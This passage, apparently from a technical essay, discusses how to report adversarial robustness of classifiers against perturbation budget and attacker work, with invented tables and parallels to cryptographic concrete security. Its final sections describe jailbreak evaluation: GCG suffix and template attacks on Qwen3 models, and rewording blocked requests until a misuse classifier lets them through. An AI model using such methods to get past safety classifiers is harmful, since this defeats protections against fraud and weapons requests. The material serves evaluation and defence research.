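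A figure for attacker work needs a unit and an explanation of what the unit counts. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robust image classifiers and counted every forward or backward pass as a "query". One gradient evaluation counts as two queries because it takes one forward and one backward pass. These are not the queries of a black-box attack, since the attackers have the full model and submit nothing to a service.

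A limit on work also differs from the average work spent. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack used an average of 6,691 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 67.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, and 195 on a network whose accuracy fell to zero. AutoAttack moves on once it has broken an image but runs its whole sequence on images it can't break, so most of its queries go to those. The 34-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much more work it takes to break an image on the first network. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, the average is very close to 200 queries plus 96 for each percentage point of robust accuracy, so it adds little information to the robust accuracy. Reporting a limit on work per image, and the share of images broken within it, avoids this problem.

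A success rate needs to be stated with the attacker's goal, such as any wrong label or one particular label, and the set of inputs used to measure it. Papers differ on whether to include images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Dong and colleagues leave them out when computing success rates for attacks that aim at any wrong label, and the figures below follow that rule.

A report that gives the attack's success rate then also has to give ordinary accuracy. The first network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so the attack succeeded on 21.3% of the images the network had classified correctly. The small verifiable network described earlier has accuracies of 44.73% and 32.64%, which gives a success rate of 27.0%. The success rates differ by only about six points, although the robust accuracies differ by 41,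 because the small network misclassifies most images even without an attack.

Finally, a report needs to say whether each figure comes from the best attack tried or from a certificate, and which cases nobody has tested. Figures from attacks also need a date, because a stronger attack can overturn them, as happened with MeanSparse.

### The statement as a function

Filling in the sentence for many pairs of epsilon and work gives the function *S* from the previous section, with the best possible attack in place of a particular one:

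$$S_f^{a}(\varepsilon,w)=\max_{A}\ \{\text{share of correctly classified inputs that attack } A \text{ breaks}\}$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *a* is the attacker's access, and *A* ranges over every attack that stays within the perturbation budget and uses at most *w* work on each input. Experiments cover only some of these attacks, so they give lower bounds on *S*. A certificate gives an upper bound on *S* that holds for every *w*.

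Cryptographers use a similar form, called concrete security. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, write the security of an encryption scheme *SE* as

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\text{lor-cpa}}_{SE}(k;\ t,\ q_e,\ \mu_e)$$

The superscript names the attack model ("lor" for left-or-right, "cpa" for chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker submits pairs of messages, gets back encryptions of either all the left ones or all the right ones, and has to tell which. The security parameter *k* typically sets the key length. The other arguments are the attacker's resources: running time *t*, the number of encryption queries *qₑ*, and the amount of ciphertext received *μₑ*. The value is the largest advantage any attacker with those resources can have.

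Bellare and colleagues list the resources separately because attackers usually find it harder to obtain genuine ciphertexts than to compute on their own machines. A statement about a classifier can also list resources separately. For a black-box attack, *w* could be a pair of limits, one on queries to the service and one on the attacker's own computation.

A bound proved under one attack model does not carry over to another. Bellare and colleagues prove bounds for three ways of encrypting long messages against chosen-plaintext attacks, and note that simple attacks break all three if the attacker can also have ciphertexts decrypted. Likewise, a robustness table for l-infinity changes does not apply to lines drawn across a digit.

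Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes the approach, which he developed with Phillip Rogaway, and gives an example with numbers. The CBC MAC is a method of attaching a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. An attacker who has seen *q* tagged messages of *n* blocks each can forge a tag for a new message with probability at most

$$\delta+\frac{3q^2n^2+1}{2^{l}}$$

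where *l* is the block length in bits and *δ* is the attacker's chance of telling the underlying cipher from a random function. With 64-bit blocks and messages of 16 blocks, the second term is about 0.004% after a million messages, 0.4% after ten million and 42% after a hundred million. The bound says nothing useful beyond about 155 million messages, and the best attack Bellare cites needs about four billion.

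Bellare says that attacks measure how insecure a scheme is and proofs measure how secure it is. Similarly, measured attack success shows how vulnerable a classifier is and a certificate shows how robust it is, except that a certificate needs no assumption like the one about *δ*.

The maximum in the definition of *S* covers every attack, including one that copies ready-made adversarial examples from a look-up table, as in the jailbreak case described earlier. The cryptographic definition mostly avoids this weakness because each test uses a fresh random key, which makes such a table far less useful, and because Bellare and colleagues count the length of the attacker's program as part of its running time. A published classifier doesn't change between tests, and an altered CIFAR-10 image takes only 3,072 bytes to store. Anyone reporting a work figure for a classifier should therefore include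 the computation behind anything the attacker prepared in advance, or state that the figure excludes it.

### An invented example

The figures below are invented, and the two classifiers are unrelated to the ones with triggers described earlier. The attacker has full access to the model and succeeds by causing any wrong label. Each cell gives the share of correctly classified images for which the best tested attack produced a wrong label within the stated number of gradient evaluations per image.

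| Classifier | Budget (l-infinity) | 10² evaluations | 10⁴ evaluations | 10⁶ evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/255 | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| A | 8/255 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 4/255 | 2% | 12% | 29% |
| B | 8/255 | 5% | 25% | 50% |

Along a row, epsilon stays the same and the attacker's work increases. Classifier A's rows are almost flat, since a hundred evaluations break nearly every image that a million would. The share of images broken rises along classifier B's rows, from 5% to 50% at the larger epsilon. Down a column, the work stays the same and epsilon increases. Doubling epsilon adds 21 percentage points for both classifiers in the last column, but only 3 points for B in the first.

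The classifiers look equal if you read only the last column. If both classify 90% of unaltered images correctly, an evaluator who used a million gradient evaluations per image would report a robust accuracy of 45% for each at 8/255.

How much B's slower rise matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a single success at 8/255 and has plenty of images can run 100 evaluations on each. On average, this takes about two images (200 evaluations) against A and about 20 images (2,000 evaluations) against B. An attacker who wants to break half of all the images needs up to 10,000 evaluations per image against A and up to a million against B.

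A flat row can mean that the attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples or that it is stuck, as happened when Djilani and colleagues ran transfer attacks against the adversarially trained ImageNet network.

### Certificates and untested cells

Suppose B's developers also have certificates at 1/255 for 92% of the images B classifies correctly. These invented figures add a column for unlimited attacker work to B's table.

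| Budget | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | Any amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 1% | Untested | At most 8% (certificate) |
| 4/255 | 2% | 12% | 29% | No certificate |
| 8/255 | 5% | 25% | 50% | No certificate |

A zero in the untested cell would be wrong. The true value is at least 1%, because an attacker with a million evaluations can stop after 10,000, and at most 8%, because of the certificates. The 29% in the cell below is not an upper limit, since a better attack might raise both numbers.

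For the small verifiable network on RobustBench, AutoAttack's 27.0% at 8/255 would stand beside a certified limit of 27.9%.

### When one classifier beats another

One classifier dominates another if attacks succeed against it no more often in any cell and less often in at least one. B dominates A in the invented table. If B is also at least as accurate on unaltered images, a buyer can prefer it without knowing who the attackers are or how much work they will put in, provided the figures are reliable.

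Scionis and colleagues use dominance to save computation. They attacked a network by Gowal and colleagues with 12,000 queries per image and a candidate by Maini and colleagues with 4,000. The candidate's accuracy was lower than the Gowal network's at every l-infinity budget, and more queries could only lower it further, so an evaluator could reject the candidate without running the other 8,000. This comparison holds for the attacks they used, but a new attack might bring the Gowal network's accuracy below the candidate's. Ruling that out requires a successful attack on the less robust classifier and a certificate for the more robust one, such as an attack that breaks 28% of the first classifier's images and a proof that no attack can break more than 20% of the second's.

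The result also holds only for l-infinity changes. An l1 budget limits the sum of the changes instead of the largest one. At an l1 budget of 12, the Maini network kept 40.3% accuracy and the Gowal network only 7.8%.

When each of two classifiers has the lower attack success rate in some cells of their tables, their ranking depends on the attacker. Suppose a third invented classifier, C, has attack success rates of 20% at 4/255 and 35% at 8/255, regardless of attacker work. At both budgets, B is more robust than C against attackers who stop at 100 or 10,000 evaluations, but less robust against those who use a million. If some attackers at 8/255 stop at 100 evaluations and the rest use a million, the average success rate is lower against C than against B only when more than two thirds of the attacks use a million.

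Classifier rankings also often change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack's results at different l2 budgets, and 17 moved by at least five places. They propose ranking networks by the area under the curve of accuracy against epsilon. This avoids choosing one epsilon, but it gives equal weight to every distance up to a maximum, which is also an assumption about attackers.

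Attacker work affected their rankings much less. They produced one ranking for each combination of two datasets and four distance measures, and six of the eight kept the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. But these limits differ only by a factor of three, and even the lowest allows about 2,000 gradient evaluations, so the comparison would not show a difference like the one between A and B at 100 evaluations.

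For language models, the changes an attacker is allowed to make to the prompt can determine which model ranks as more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen3 model with a safety-trained one. GCG's suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests against the ordinary model and 67% against the safety-trained one, and they succeeded more often against the safety-trained model at every amount of computation. The template attack always succeeded less often against the safety-trained model, where it needed 24.5 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the requests, compared with 21.2 for the ordinary model.

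If the rule allows only a suffix, the ordinary model is therefore safer against these attacks. If the rule allows any rewording, an attacker who wants to succeed on half of the requests would choose the template attack, because GCG needs 189 TFLOPs to reach that success rate even against the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model is then slightly harder to break.

### A published figure rewritten

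The first entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list reports 73.71% robust accuracy. Its information fits the template as follows.

| Part | What the entry gives |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | l-infinity, up to 8/255 |
| Access | Full model |
| Work | |
| Success | 21.3% of correctly classified test images, any wrong label |
| Ordinary accuracy | 93.68% |
| Status | Best attack tried (AutoAttack), no certificate |
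| Date of the attack | |

Written as a sentence, it reads "As of ____, AutoAttack made the network misclassify 21.3% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, when an attacker with full access to the model could change each colour value by up to 8/255 and spend at most ____ on each photograph."

AutoAttack's standard settings would give only an upper limit for the missing attacker work figure. In a table like the one for A and B, the entry fills one cell in the 8/255 row and leaves the 4/255 row empty. Whoever runs the attack could fill most of the 8/255 row with little extra effort by recording the step at which each image was first misclassified.

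### A misuse classifier for a language model

A misuse classifier blocks chatbot requests for help with harmful activities such as fraud or building weapons. An attacker rewords a blocked request until it gets through. The size of the change matters little to the attacker, as long as the new prompt still gets the help the original asked for. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, which an attacker can alter freely as long as it still does its damage.

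The permitted change can therefore combine several limits. A limit on fluency, such as the bigram perplexity used by Boreiko and colleagues, excludes strings of random tokens. A limit on length excludes attacks that bury the request in pages of other text. A condition on intent excludes harmless prompts, which would otherwise count as successes as soon as the classifier let them through. With invented numbers, a statement might read:

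> As of 1 March 2026, the best attack tried got 30 of 200 blocked requests past the classifier. The attacker could reword each request in up to 300 tokens, but had to keep the intent unchanged and the bigram perplexity of every eight-token run below 38,276. The attacker could submit up to 50 prompts per request and saw only "blocked" or "allowed" in response.

The statement should also list the actions the attacker may not take. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the attacker could not write the start of the model's answer, remove the developer's standing instructions or change the format of the conversation.

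Preserved intent is the hardest of these limits to check, because it requires judging whether the reworded prompt still asks for the same thing. Evaluators usually leave this to another language model, which makes mistakes. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a judge able to recognise every jailbreak would itself solve the jailbreak problem. Evaluators should therefore name the judge and report how often people agreed with it on a sample.

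The counterpart of ordinary accuracy is the share of harmless prompts that the classifier blocks. If the table left this out, a classifier that blocked every prompt would show perfect results.

### Objections to the two-axis form

Better attacks will lower the work figures. Suppose someone publishes an attack that breaks 50% of B's images at 8/255 within 100 gradient evaluations. B's row changes from 5%, 25% and 50% to 50% in every cell, and B loses its advantage over A at that budget. The last cell, which determines the robust accuracy figure, hasn't changed. Work figures can go out of date even when robust accuracy does not, so a buyer should trust B's first column less than a certificate. The old entries are still a correct record of what an earlier attack achieved, provided they include the attack's name and a date.

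Cheaper computing is easier to deal with. A gradient evaluation on a given network takes the same number of operations every year, so the table doesn't change. If prices halve every two years, as assumed earlier, an attacker with a fixed amount of money can afford the next column to the right about every 13 years. Prices belong on a separate line with their own date.

A table of percentages can also suggest more precision than the tests support. Scionis and colleagues used a reasonable 1,000 images per network, but a 29% success rate still has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A difference between 28% for one classifier and 29% for another would be within that margin, while the gap between A's 28% and B's 2% is far too large to be chance. The limited precision also makes it reasonable to space the table's columns a hundredfold apart.

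*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that tests of attacks often lack common standards for models, metrics, correct implementations and fair limits on computation. Tables from different teams may therefore differ because of the attack software as well as sampling error, so rankings are safest within a single team's table.

The most serious objection is that a weak attack makes a defence look as if it takes a lot of work to break. An evaluator might see B's rising rows because its adversarial examples really are hard to find, or because B masks its gradients and he used an attack that works poorly against masking. A table based on l2 PGD alone would have made the reward-trained network described earlier look resistant, but that resistance disappears when the attacker uses a surrogate.

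Standard attack ensembles can mislead in the same way. On one ImageNet network, at an l2 budget of 3.0, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%. The ensemble of attacks built by Scionis and colleagues reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries per image, less than half of what AutoAttack appears to use on an image that stays correctly classified.

If success rates rise across a row, the evaluator should look for a better attack before claiming that the classifier takes a lot of work to break. He should try an adaptive attack designed for the defence, examples transferred from a surrogate, and an attack that uses no gradients, then enter the highest success rate in each cell. If he has not tried an adaptive attack, the low rates in the first columns show only that the attacks he ran were slow.
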